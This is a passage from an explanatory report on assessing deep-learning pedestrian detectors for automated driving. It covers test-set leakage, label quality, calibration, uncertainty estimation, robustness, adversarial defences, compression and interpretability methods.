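Under MA-6, engineers record details such as lighting, posture and distance for each image, look for patterns in the errors, and then change the network or add training data. Willers and colleagues also want them to examine correct answers given with high uncertainty, since the network may have been right by luck. Each round improves the detector but makes the test data less valuable.

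### Test images that are too familiar

If developers keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test set, they are partly training it on that set. SC-7 covers this problem and the more direct one of having closely related images in both the training and test sets.

If a program randomly assigns 80 of 100 frames of a woman with a red umbrella to training and the other 20 to testing, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. The network can then score well by memorizing the umbrella, even if it would fail to detect another woman with a blue one.

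A less visible problem is that repeated testing can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a team compares 20 detectors on 1,000 pedestrians, and each has a true miss rate of 5 per cent. If their random errors are independent, the best detector will appear to miss only about 3.7 per cent by chance, although it is no better than the others.

A team can look for near-duplicates across the training and test sets and count the recording sessions, places and days they share. It can also compare scores on the original test set and a new one. A large drop on the new set suggests the original score was too high.

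Data partitioning guidelines (MA-7) forbid splitting a video sequence between sets and can require test images from different days and places. Reviewers check whether the team followed the rules. Cityscapes goes further by keeping each city in a single set. Teams can also withhold a final test set from developers, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that information still leaks if developers keep submitting new versions and seeing the scores. They cite research in which such leakage could make the performance estimate unreliable, though it did not necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model.

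This is the easiest of the six data concerns to control, but the rules have drawbacks. Labelled images are expensive, and a team that uses each test set only once needs more of them. Stricter separation also makes a poor score harder to interpret. If a detector does worse in a new city, it may have memorised the old one, or the new city may contain different streets. Sets split by city also still have some things in common, such as the camera model.

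### Missing and wrong labels

SC-8 is the concern that the results depend on label quality. Engineers use labels to train the network and to test it, so the same mistake can affect both.

Suppose labellers tend to overlook people half hidden behind parked vans. The network learns to treat such people as background. If the test labels have the same gap, these misses will not count as errors, and each unlabelled person that a better detector finds will count as a false alarm.

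If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the labellers marked only 950, a detector might miss all 50 unmarked people and 20 others. Its measured miss rate would be 20 out of 950, or 2.1 per cent, but its true miss rate would be 70 out of 1,000, or 7 per cent. Collecting more images labelled the same way would not reduce the difference.

Random labelling errors are less harmful, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a little label noise in training may even help a network generalise. The kind of errors in a dataset therefore matters as well as the number. To assess both, engineers can have two people label the same sample independently, then count and study their disagreements. Software can also flag suspicious labels for checking. Abrecht and colleagues cite a tool that found several types of error in both public and private datasets.

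Labelling guidelines (MA-8) set rules for the particular task and require checks that labellers follow them. The rules for boxes must specify whether the box around a half-hidden person covers the visible part or the whole body. Willers and colleagues also want labellers to record the weather and other conditions, which helps with SC-1 because engineers can then count how often each condition appears.

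Comparing the labels of two people will not expose a bad rule that both of them follow. If the guidelines exclude anyone more than half hidden, neither the comparison nor a review will show that a relevant pedestrian is missing. Simulators avoid mistakes caused by fatigue or carelessness, but their labels still follow rules that people wrote, which can also be wrong.

### What the synthetic pedestrians showed

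With synthetic images, the project could change one thing at a time, which is almost impossible on a real street. Intel's team used VALERIE to render about 30,000 images with one person in each. They moved and turned the person, varied what stood in front of the person, and compared dark with bright clothing. They measured how accurately two segmentation networks, both trained on Cityscapes, labelled the pixels.

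The Detectron2 network remained stable until about 35 per cent of the person was hidden, while DeepLabV3+ began to get worse at about 15 per cent. Fraunhofer's example operational design domain for a pedestrian detector includes people who are up to half hidden, so both networks would deteriorate well within it. Individual results varied widely around these trends because sunlight, shadows and the person's direction also changed, so occlusion alone was a poor predictor of how well a network would perform on a particular image.

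In a second experiment, the team looked for people whom a detector missed for no obvious reason. They rendered 2,640 images and tested a box detector trained on synthetic pedestrians. They counted only people who were less than 25 per cent hidden and whose boxes were more than a tenth of the image's width and more than a tenth of its height. These people should have been easy to detect, but the detector missed six of the human models at least some of the time. It never detected a doctor in white clothes. A woman and a man in traditional Arab dress were also among those it missed most often, while it missed a woman in summer clothes only a few times.

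The team concluded that the training data probably lacked people like the doctor and the two in Arab dress, and that adding them would fix the failures. This is plausible, but the team did not retrain the detector in this experiment to check. The human models also differed in several ways at once, so the result cannot separate the effect of the white coat from that of the doctor's build or posture, or show whether clothing or ethnicity made the other two hard to detect. To find out, the team would have to put the same clothes on different bodies.

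The consortium also produced a larger dataset for this kind of analysis, described in *SynPeDS* (2022). It contains synthetic camera images, detailed information about each pedestrian and the surroundings, and matching LiDAR data for some of the images. The partners designed some scenes to cover conditions they considered relevant to safety or likely to reduce performance. They did not claim that the dataset was complete or free of bias.

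All these results are open to the earlier objection that a network may react differently to real images. Another Intel experiment shows that even differences a person would hardly notice can affect a network. When the team added a little random noise to a test image, two of three networks improved at first and got worse only as the noise increased. The team attributed the improvement to slight noise in the training images, which the clean test image lacked.

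Engineers can make synthetic images more like real ones. Intel's team simulated sensor noise, blur and the colour fringes that lenses produce, and adjusted these effects to match Cityscapes. In the project's work, this kind of tuning improved the performance of DeepLabV3+ on real Cityscapes images. It reduces the gap between synthetic and real images for one camera and one dataset, but a car with a different camera would need its own adjustment and comparison with real images.

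Evidence from real photographs also shows that detectors can have the kind of bias that the doctor experiment suggested. Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, trained a second model to predict from factors such as occlusion and contrast whether a pedestrian should be detectable. When the model predicted a detection but the detector missed the person, they looked for a bias in the training data. On two real datasets, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, they found biases related to posture, ethnicity and location. Hagn's dissertation reports that this method and the search with rendered images influenced the design of VALERIE22 and SynPeDS. These results support looking for such biases, but they do not confirm that the particular people missed in the simulator would also be missed on the street.

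More recent work has used generative AI to give simulated pedestrians more varied faces, which made 2D detection more robust in tests that mixed real and synthetic images. In 3D detection from laser points, the researchers found that networks were sensitive to differences in the simulated bodies' shape, which new facial textures do not change. A synthetic pedestrian can therefore be good enough for one of the project's detector variants and unsuitable for another.

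## Why can a detector be overconfident, unstable or too slow, and what was proposed?

A detector can fail even when its training data are good. It may give a wrong answer with high confidence (SC-5), lose a pedestrian when the image becomes slightly blurred (SC-6), or find the pedestrian too late for the car to stop (the efficiency concern). Some remedies conflict, because a common way to get better confidence values is to run the network many times on each image, which slows detection.

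### Where confidence values come from

Willers and colleagues give two reasons why a network sometimes can't predict accurately. It may have had too little suitable training data, or the image may be ambiguous, for example from motion blur. More training data can help only with the first problem. A reliable confidence value would drop in both cases.

The usual confidence value comes from a function called softmax. The network's last layer produces a raw score, z, for each category, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

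pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are two categories, pedestrian and background, with raw scores of 2 and 0. The probability of "pedestrian" is then 0.88. With scores of 4 and 0, the answer is the same but the confidence rises to 0.98.

Training tends to make the scores larger. The loss on an image is −log p for the correct label, so doubling the scores in the example reduces it from 0.13 to 0.02. A network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can keep lowering its loss by producing larger scores, without getting more images right. On new images it makes more mistakes, but its scores are still large. Willers and colleagues cite experiments that found this overconfidence in networks trained with softmax and the standard loss.

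Unfamiliar images can make overconfidence worse. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network's raw scores piecewise linear, meaning that they change at a constant rate within each region of possible inputs. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the gap between two scores can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2 and 0.99995 at a distance of 20. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that such networks can reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Camera images can't be infinitely far away because pixel values are bounded, but the proof still shows that high softmax confidence is no evidence that an image resembles the training data.

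Engineers can correct the confidence values after training. One simple method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant chosen using images held back from training. A constant of 2 would turn scores of 4 and 0 into 2 and 0, lowering the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88 without changing the answer. But a constant that suits summer images may not suit snowy ones, and dividing by it does not stop the scores from growing with distance.

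### Measuring calibration

Confidence values are well calibrated if the network is right as often as they imply. Of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9, for example, 90 should be correct. To check this, engineers sort the detections into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. Willers and colleagues discuss two summary measures, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error (MCE). In their usual form they are:

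ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

MCE = the largest value of |acc(b) − conf(b)| in any bin

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total number of detections, acc(b) is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all detections in the bin. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 detections.

| Bin | Detections | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
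|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 400 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Both merged | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

With two bins, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, and the MCE is 0.15. With one bin, both are 0 for the same detector, because overconfidence in one group cancels out underconfidence in the other.

Merging the bins hides errors that would matter in a car. The high-confidence group contains 90 false detections, although we would expect only 30 from its confidence values. An emergency braking system that filters out detections with confidence below 0.7 could discard the whole low-confidence group, including 300 correct detections.

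Willers and colleagues see this dependence on the number of bins as the main drawback of both measures. Using many narrow bins does not solve it, because each bin then holds fewer detections and chance has a larger effect. In a perfectly calibrated bin of ten detections with a confidence of 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07. With 1,000 detections, the gap is below 0.01. A team therefore has to report its bins along with the result, and comparing two detectors means little unless both use the same bins.

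In object detection, calibration can also vary with a box's position and size, according to the consortium's literature survey. A detector might be too confident about small, distant people and not confident enough about large, near ones, and a single error figure could again hide this by averaging over them. The survey describes an extended version of the ECE that also sorts detections by position and size. However, the additional bins require more test data, and the values will be least reliable for the rarest combinations.

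Both measures also leave out every pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box. Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 810 of them mark real people. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the images contain 1,000 people, the detector missed 190 of them, but this doesn't affect the ECE because a missing box has no confidence value. Semantic segmentation is better in this respect because it gives every pixel a probability, including the pixels of a person it has labelled as road. Good calibration can help the car determine which of a box detector's detections to trust, but a low ECE is not evidence that the road is clear.

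Nagel describes the project's scheme as covering both whether the confidence values are reliable and what the rest of the system uses them for. A well-calibrated value of 0.6 can be useful to a module that combines camera and LiDAR data, but it may be dangerous if the next module deletes every detection below 0.7.

### Monte Carlo dropout

The project's example of a method for SC-5 was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout itself is an older training technique. At each training step, the program sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on:

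1. The program switches off a random selection of internal values and runs the image through the network.
2. It repeats this many times with the same image and a new random selection each time.
3. It averages the outputs to get the prediction.
4. It measures how far the outputs differ and uses the spread as an estimate of uncertainty.

For one person, five runs might give probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.94, with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. For a person in an unusual pose, the five runs might give 0.99, 0.35, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The first run alone would have suggested near certainty in both cases. Repeated runs may also give some warning of a missed pedestrian if a box appears in only some of them.

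The statistical justification for the method is that many different sets of weights could fit the training data about equally well, and an ideal prediction would average over all of them. Each random selection acts as a slightly different network, so the runs roughly sample these possibilities. Where the training data clearly determine the answer, their predictions should be similar.

But the variants can agree and still be wrong, because they share most of their weights and learned from the same images. If those images contained nobody like the doctor in white clothes whom Intel's test detector never found, every variant may classify her as background. The consortium's survey notes that Monte Carlo dropout can still make overconfident false predictions, and that its estimates are less diverse than those from an ensemble of separately trained networks.

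Its other drawback is computing time, because the survey estimates that the method takes 20 to 100 times as much computation as a single run. Applying dropout only in the last layer reduces this to 2 to 10 times as much, because the earlier layers then run only once. However, this version measures only the uncertainty that arises in the last layer.

If one run takes 10 milliseconds, twenty runs in sequence take 200 milliseconds. That is four cycles of driving software that works at 20 cycles a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel, but only if it has enough spare capacity.

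Hüger says the method could be used at both design time and run time. Computing time matters much less at design time. Nagel describes a 2020 plan to monitor networks with an uncertainty estimate and, when an image pushes the estimate above a threshold, to add more images of that kind to the test data. The estimate needs no labels, so engineers could search a very large collection of recordings and pay people to label only the selected images. The plan would miss images on which the network is wrong but certain, which are the ones SC-5 covers.

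After the project, *Defensive Perception* (2023) also proposed Monte Carlo dropout for use on the road. It puts a segmentation network inside a monitor based on this method, which is meant to recognise when the car is leaving its operational design domain. *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods*, a project's blog post on netidee, a site for internet projects in Austria, compares several methods on images that differ from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble were both slower than the unmodified detector and gave worse uncertainty estimates. This was one informal test and may not hold for other detectors, but it shows that engineers can't assume the additional runs these methods need are worth the extra time.

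Other methods estimate uncertainty without repeated runs. One calculates how much the network's weights would have to change if its answer were correct, on the assumption that wrong answers conflict more with what the network has learned. Researchers in the project found that this measure did not correlate with measures based on the output, and that combining the two gave better uncertainty estimates for object detection.

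### Corrupted images

Brittleness, SC-6, means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Willers and colleagues include changes from noise, weather, shifts and rotations, as well as those an attacker designs. According to the consortium's survey, robustness to ordinary disturbances is highly relevant to safety, while robustness to attacks may be more a matter of security.

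Nagel describes how the partners measured brittleness with the project's metric, which was performance on corrupted images. They used software to add a disturbance to clean images, then compared the network's performance on the two versions. The pedestrians stay where they were, so nobody has to label the new images, and the disturbance is the only difference between the versions.

They covered three disturbances with tools from three partners:

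- sun and brightness, with a testing framework from the company Merantix
- random noise, with a tool from Opel
- local motion blur, with a framework from the company neurocat

They ran the tests on a basic network and on one trained with AugMix, a method published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2019. AugMix starts with an ordinary training image and makes several altered copies. Each copy goes through a short random chain of simple operations, such as a change of contrast or a small rotation. The program then blends the copies and mixes the result with the original:

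new image = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁ × copy₁ + w₂ × copy₂ + w₃ × copy₃)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending produces varied images and keeps most of them recognisable, whereas a long chain of strong operations could make the picture unrecognisable. The published method also adds a loss term that grows when the network's outputs for the original and mixed versions differ.

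Engineers have to adapt this procedure for pedestrian detection. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it for image classification, where rotating an image slightly does not change its label. In detection, rotation moves a pedestrian out of the labelled box, and blending shifted copies can turn one pedestrian into several faint ones. The simplest solution is to use only operations that change colours and brightness, but this reduces the variety.

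Hüger lists better robustness and generalisation as benefits of AugMix and reports an evaluation on 14 "real-world" corruptions that were not used in training. The test corruptions must be kept out of training because a network trained on one type of blur may do well on that blur and fail on another. A test with familiar corruptions would therefore overstate the network's robustness.

It can still be hard to decide which of two networks is safer. Suppose the basic network scores 80 per cent on clean images and 50 per cent on corrupted ones, while the AugMix network scores 78 and 60. The AugMix network has the better average if more than one image in six is corrupted. But on a rainy evening nearly every frame may be corrupted, and the basic network would then perform poorly for the whole drive. The small loss on clean images also matters, because most driving takes place in good conditions.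 The partners therefore had to show that each training method improved robustness and that its side effects were negligible.

Another weak point of such tests is the choice of disturbances. Brightness and random noise are easy to simulate. Fog is harder because it hides a distant person much more than a near one, and a uniform grey layer over the picture doesn't reproduce this. The survey warns that standard sets of corruptions may not match the conditions in which a network will work, and that a good result on them could make engineers overconfident. Three disturbances are a reasonable start for a method, but they cover only a small part of a real car's ODD.

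### Unsteady results between frames

Two consecutive video frames may look the same to a person but differ in thousands of pixels. A brittle detector can therefore find a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next.

The average detection rate is a poor measure of a detector's stability over time. Suppose two detectors each find a pedestrian in 10 of 20 frames, a rate of 50 per cent. One finds her in every second frame, so tracking software can fill the gaps. The other finds her in the first ten frames and then loses her for half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

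Valeo tried to make segmentation steadier by averaging the network's feature maps over consecutive frames. Feature maps are grids of numbers, produced by each layer, that record where certain patterns occur in the image. According to Nagel, averaging them improved the result in some scenes, but it needed a camera with a high frame rate and a slow-moving car. At higher speeds, a pedestrian's position in the image changes more between frames, so the average mixes her features with those of the background.

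Valeo therefore planned to use optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved, to shift the old feature maps into their new positions before combining them. Calibrated confidence values would determine how much weight the old maps received, so this remedy for brittleness depends on solving SC-5. If the network was confidently wrong in one frame, the method could carry the mistake into the next.

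Another approach works on single frames and gives the network a second task during training. In work from the project, a segmentation network that also learned to estimate distances was more robust on Cityscapes and KITTI. The two tasks share most of their layers, so they need less computing time than two separate networks would.

### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network fail. The change may be too small for a person to notice. The threat to a real car depends on what an attacker can do.

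Mitigation MA-4 on the Bosch list therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what the defender assumes about the attacker. A common model in research allows changes to any pixel within a fixed budget:

|change in each pixel| ≤ ε

A small ε limits the attacker to changes that are hard to see. Willers and colleagues consider this threat model largely unrealistic for cars, because the attacker would need access to the pixel data inside the vehicle. They take physical attacks more seriously. A sticker on a road sign or on the camera requires no access to the car's electronics, and a sticker in the street can affect every car that passes. They also stress that there is no default threat model, so each team must choose and justify one.

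After that choice, the team needs a defence. In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging change that the threat model allows and trains the network to give the correct answer anyway. This leads to a problem with two parts:

minimise over the weights: the average of [the maximum over allowed changes of the loss]

A common method for the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that increase the loss and brings it back within the budget after each step. With ten steps, one training update takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the finished network runs no slower.

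PGD may not find the worst possible change, so a network that resists the changes it finds may still fail on others. Its advantage is that engineers can replace the pixel budget with rotations or stickers. Willers and colleagues describe an alternative with a mathematical guarantee. It calculates an outer limit on everything the ReLUs could produce under the allowed changes and uses that limit to bound the loss. Training takes considerably longer, and the guarantee applies only to the chosen threat model, so a bound for tiny pixel changes does not cover a sticker.

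By 2020, Willers and colleagues regarded these two as the only defences with some effect and some acceptance in the field. Several others looked good when published but soon failed. One trained a network on the softened outputs of another, and one compressed each image as a JPEG to remove the attacker's changes. Others made it hard to calculate which changes would increase the loss. This stops a simple search for an attack but leaves the network's weak points in place, and researchers found them by other means.

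The second method in Hüger's example is a filter that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2020. They looked at adversarial changes in the frequency domain, where an image is represented as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns instead of a grid of pixels. Changes that were invisible in the picture left strong traces in this representation. Hüger's slides show averages over 2,975 images for several kinds of attack and describe the traces as independent of the type of image and attack.

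If that is true, engineers can calculate one filter in advance and use it for every image. The defence converts the image into frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, converts the result back into pixels and passes it to the network. A Wiener filter, the type used here, has the general form:

factor = S ÷ (S + N)

The factor for each frequency is S / (S + N), where S is the typical strength of clean images at that frequency and N is the strength of the disturbance. If S is 9 and N is 1, the factor is 0.9 and almost everything gets through. If S is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.25 and only a quarter gets through. The method needs no retraining and only a little computation for each image.

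However, like JPEG compression, the filter changes the input before the network sees it. Tests with attacks designed against the unprotected network can't show whether the filter would stop an attacker who knows about it. Engineers would have to attack the filter and the network together to find out. The filter also weakens real detail in the frequencies it suppresses, which could make small, distant pedestrians harder to detect. The traces in the slides come from digital attacks on pixels, so they provide little evidence about the stickers that Willers and colleagues consider the more realistic threat.

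The consortium's survey, published near the end of the project, still considered adversarial training one of the most effective defences, though slow. It also noted that most published attacks targeted image classification and assumed full knowledge of the network, which a real attacker would usually lack. But some attacks that fool one network also fool others, so keeping the design secret gives only partial protection.

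Another option is to detect the attack and let the car react, for example by relying on LiDAR. A second network can check for signs of manipulation, and high uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout may also indicate it. Willers and colleagues note that an attacker could target the second network too, so its makers would have to show that it is robust.

### Late detections and smaller networks

The efficiency concern includes answers that arrive too late, and a late answer can be as serious as a wrong one. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, ignoring the delay in the brakes. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead and the detector and the rest of the software take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels 2.8 metres before braking and stops just in time. If they take 0.3 seconds, it hits the person at about 16 km/h.

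A detector's average running time does not show whether it is always fast enough. Some designs take longer when the image contains many possible objects, so a detector that usually takes 40 milliseconds but sometimes takes 150 may miss its deadline at a crowded crossing, where a delay is especially dangerous. Engineers therefore need to know the longest running time on the computer that the car will use, with all its other software running.

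Compressing the network can make a detector faster. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely. With 8 bits, a weight between −1 and 1 can take 256 values about 0.008 apart, while with 3 bits it can take only 8, about 0.29 apart. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

The survey cites work that combined pruning and quantisation to make two well-known image classifiers 35 and 49 times smaller without any loss of accuracy. Those networks were far bigger than they needed to be, and for a more compact design the factor was about 10. A smaller network is not always faster, because pruning scattered individual weights saves time only if the hardware can skip the removed weights.

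Compression can also make a network less robust without affecting the usual score. Some pruning methods cut the parts whose removal would increase the training loss least. If only ten of 10,000 training images show heavy snow, a group of weights that helps only in those conditions has almost no effect on the total loss and may be among the first removed. The survey reports research in which simple compression made networks less robust to attacks. Quantisation can also make most of a layer's weights less precise if the layer contains an outlier. If one weight is 10 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the same 256 values have to cover a range ten times as wide, which leaves fewer values for the ordinary weights.

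The project proposed making robustness a goal during compression, which Hüger's list of mechanisms calls "robustness-focussed compression". The partners pruned and quantised a segmentation network while also training it to withstand corrupted images, and reported that both its performance and its robustness improved. Most other research on the subject had used small image-classification datasets, so there was little evidence for pedestrian detection.

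Compressing a network changes its weights and may change its confidence values. If engineers measure calibration and robustness before compression, they have to repeat the tests on the final version, using the hardware that will run it in the car.

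## What makes a pedestrian detector hard to assess, and what was proposed?

A team with good data and a fast, well-calibrated detector still has to show that the detector is safe enough. Three of the project's concerns make this difficult. Nobody can trace how the network produces its output (SC-3), the output may contradict common sense (insufficient plausibility), and the usual scores count a pedestrian just in front of the car the same as one far away (SC-9).

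### Why a fault tree does not work

A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as an emergency brake that does not engage, back to parts whose failure rates engineers know. Suppose either of two power supplies can run the camera, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. The chance that both fail is 1 in a million, but only if the failures are independent. A common cause analysis checks for independence, for example by looking for a fuse that both supplies share.

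A missed pedestrian can go at the top of such a tree, but engineers can identify few causes to put below it. A detector can have millions of weights, a large share of which contribute to any one answer, and none of them is broken when the network misses someone. A learned feature may respond to a nameless mixture of stripes, edges and shadows, so an engineer can't list it as a cause or estimate how often it fails. Common cause analysis is also difficult because engineers who don't know which features two networks use can't rule out that both depend on the same ones.

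According to Willers and colleagues, the complexity of DNNs lets them find features that no programmer could have specified, but also makes those features incomprehensible. They did not expect anyone to turn the black box into a white box in the foreseeable future, so they proposed addressing SC-3 with "gray-box" methods (MA-3), which give partial insight. They expected these methods to contribute to a safety case but not to make an analytical safety evaluation possible.

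### Heatmaps

Willers and colleagues' first example of a gray-box method is a kind of heatmap called gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which uses the feature maps of a late layer. It measures how much a small change in each map would alter the score for "pedestrian" and adds up the maps with these effects as weights:

heat = ReLU(a₁ × map₁ + a₂ × map₂ + …)

Here a₁ is the average effect of the first map on the score, and so on. The ReLU removes negative values, leaving only the areas that raised the score.

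Heatmaps can make a test result more informative. Suppose a detector finds everybody at a bus stop, but the heatmap is brightest on the shelter. The detector may miss the same people on an open road, and the test score alone would not reveal this. Willers and colleagues also suggest studying where the decisive areas usually lie for each type of object, to help estimate uncertainty. If they normally lie on a pedestrian's head and legs, a detection that depends on a patch of wall is less trustworthy.

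Another group of methods needs no access to the network's interior. These methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. With 500 patches and 10 milliseconds per run, one heatmap takes five seconds, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow in a moving car. A gradient method needs roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Besides faster heatmaps for use on the road, umlaut set out to develop a heatmap-based measure for verifying a network offline. A simple example would be the share of the heat that falls inside the pedestrian's box. A drop from 90 per cent in summer images to 50 per cent in snow would suggest that the network relies more on the background in snow.

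Heatmaps are less helpful for missed pedestrians because they explain a score, and a missed pedestrian has no detection to explain. In the laboratory, engineers can use the label to locate the pedestrian and examine the score there, but labels aren't available on the road.

Willers and colleagues add that engineers must show that the explanation method itself is trustworthy, which they call a non-trivial task. A method that simply highlighted strong edges would often mark people, because people have clear outlines, so its maps would look convincing whatever the network was doing. One check is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the score falls further than when a different area is covered. But the score may also fall because a picture with a grey square over someone's chest is unlike anything in the training data. In her talk, Schwalbe sets three conditions for any method that produces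 evidence, none of which an attractive heatmap satisfies by itself: the method must measure what is needed, it must be known to work, and engineers must have applied it correctly.

### A detector built around body parts

The second kind of gray-box method makes the network produce something interpretable, such as an object's attributes. The explanation is then part of the network's computation, so engineers do not have to reconstruct it afterwards.

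Feifel's dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) develops a detector of this type. It grew out of work in the KI Absicherung consortium and opens with an example of the problem. A current detector finds a pedestrian directly in front of the car but misses the same person when Feifel adds scattered black and white pixels to the image, and an ordinary network's output does not explain why.

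Feifel changes both the architecture and the loss so that the network organises its internal features around concepts such as body parts, each represented by a vector (a list of numbers). During training, the loss pulls features of the same body part together and pushes features of different parts apart. A close match between the features in an image and the vectors for particular body parts can then serve as evidence for a detection.

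An example with two numbers per feature shows why the separation matters. The vector for "head" is (1, 0), the vector for "leg" is (0, 1), and similarity is the cosine of the angle between vectors, a common measure. A feature of (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to "head" and 0.11 to "leg", so its meaning is clear. A feature of (0.6, 0.5) has similarities of 0.77 and 0.64, so it could be either.

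Feifel reports that this structure also improves generalisation. He trained the detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and it adapted to real scenes, which was valuable for a project that relied heavily on synthetic pedestrians. The result also complicates the 2020 definition's division between concerns that cause errors and concerns that only make a network hard to assess, because a change meant to make the network easier to understand also improved its performance. Feifel therefore treats lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency in its own right.

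A drawback of this approach is that a manufacturer has to design and train its detector this way from the start. Somebody also has to check that the vector called "arm" responds to arms and not, for example, to sleeves.

### Checking the output against common sense

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) gives examples of common-sense rules that a plausible output should follow: road users usually do not fly, cars usually have wheels, and a person on top of a bicycle is usually a cyclist. A program could test many of these rules if the detector reported wheels and limbs, but most detectors report only whole objects.

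With funding from the project, they found a way to check such rules on a finished network without changing it. Schwalbe's talk illustrates the method with the rule that where there is a head, there is a person. The published experiment used eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles instead. It works as follows:

1. A detector processes an image, and the program reads the feature maps of one of its layers.
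2. A very small added model for each body part converts these maps into a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, for example 0.9 for "arm". The researchers trained these models on images with labelled body parts.
3. The program turns the detector's boxes into a similar value for "person".
4. It checks at each pixel whether "body part" implies "person", and raises an alarm where the rule fails.

Ordinary logic would first force each value to be true or false. Fuzzy logic allows values in between. In one of the versions tested, with b for "body part" and p for "person", the truth of the rule is:

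truth = 1 − b + b × p

The alarm is 1 minus this value, or b × (1 − p). If the added model gives 0.9 for an arm and the detector gives 0.1 for a person, the alarm is 0.81. If the arm value is 0.45, the alarm is still 0.41, whereas true-or-false logic with a threshold of 0.5 would give no alarm.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would reach 1. The AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for single pixels. For whole images, it was only about 0.62 to 0.63 with Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 with EfficientDet. Fuzzy logic and calibrated values each improved the results slightly.

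The image-level result is weak for a monitor in a car. Schwalbe and colleagues report that 27.7 per cent of the test images counted as faulty. At that rate, a monitor that raised the alarm on every image would have an F1 score of 0.43. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found. The best monitor for Mask R-CNN reached 0.47. EfficientDet's monitor reached 0.76, but that detector was less accurate, and a larger share of faulty images raises the F1 score by itself.

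A threshold can favour few false alarms or few missed faults. With EfficientDet, one setting detected at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. For 100 faulty images, that means up to about 65 false alarms. With a stricter setting, at least 95 per cent of the alarms were correct, but it could detect as few as 10 per cent of the faulty images.

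The method worked better for selecting images for people to examine. In the worst violations, Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object visually cut them in two, and it seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A team can use findings like these to decide which images to add to the training data.

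They also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find boxes with nobody in them. For Mask R-CNN the AUC was about 0.93, but the best F1 score was only 0.25. False boxes made up only 1.6 per cent of the detections, so even if the rule wrongly flagged a small share of the correct boxes, these outnumbered the false boxes it correctly flagged.

Both rules depend on the small added models, which were often inaccurate. Even with the best threshold, the overlap between predicted and labelled areas in Mask R-CNN was 0.44 for eyes and 0.18 for wrists. The head-and-limbs rule also can't reveal a pedestrian if the network has registered none of their body parts. A broken rule doesn't always indicate an error, either. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that rules based on assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees, for example if a rule expects two legs and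 the pedestrian is an amputee.

### The pedestrian 500 metres away

Engineers usually judge a detector by averages such as its recall, the share of people it finds. Willers and colleagues object that these averages don't account for what the car is doing. In their example, a car with an emergency brake is travelling at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is almost certainly harmless, but it counts as much as missing someone directly in front of the car.

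The stopping distance shows how harmless it is. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, it is:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a 0.5-second delay stops in 8.5 metres, covering 4.2 metres during the delay and 4.3 metres while braking. The pedestrian is almost 60 times as far away, and the detector will have hundreds more frames in which to detect her.

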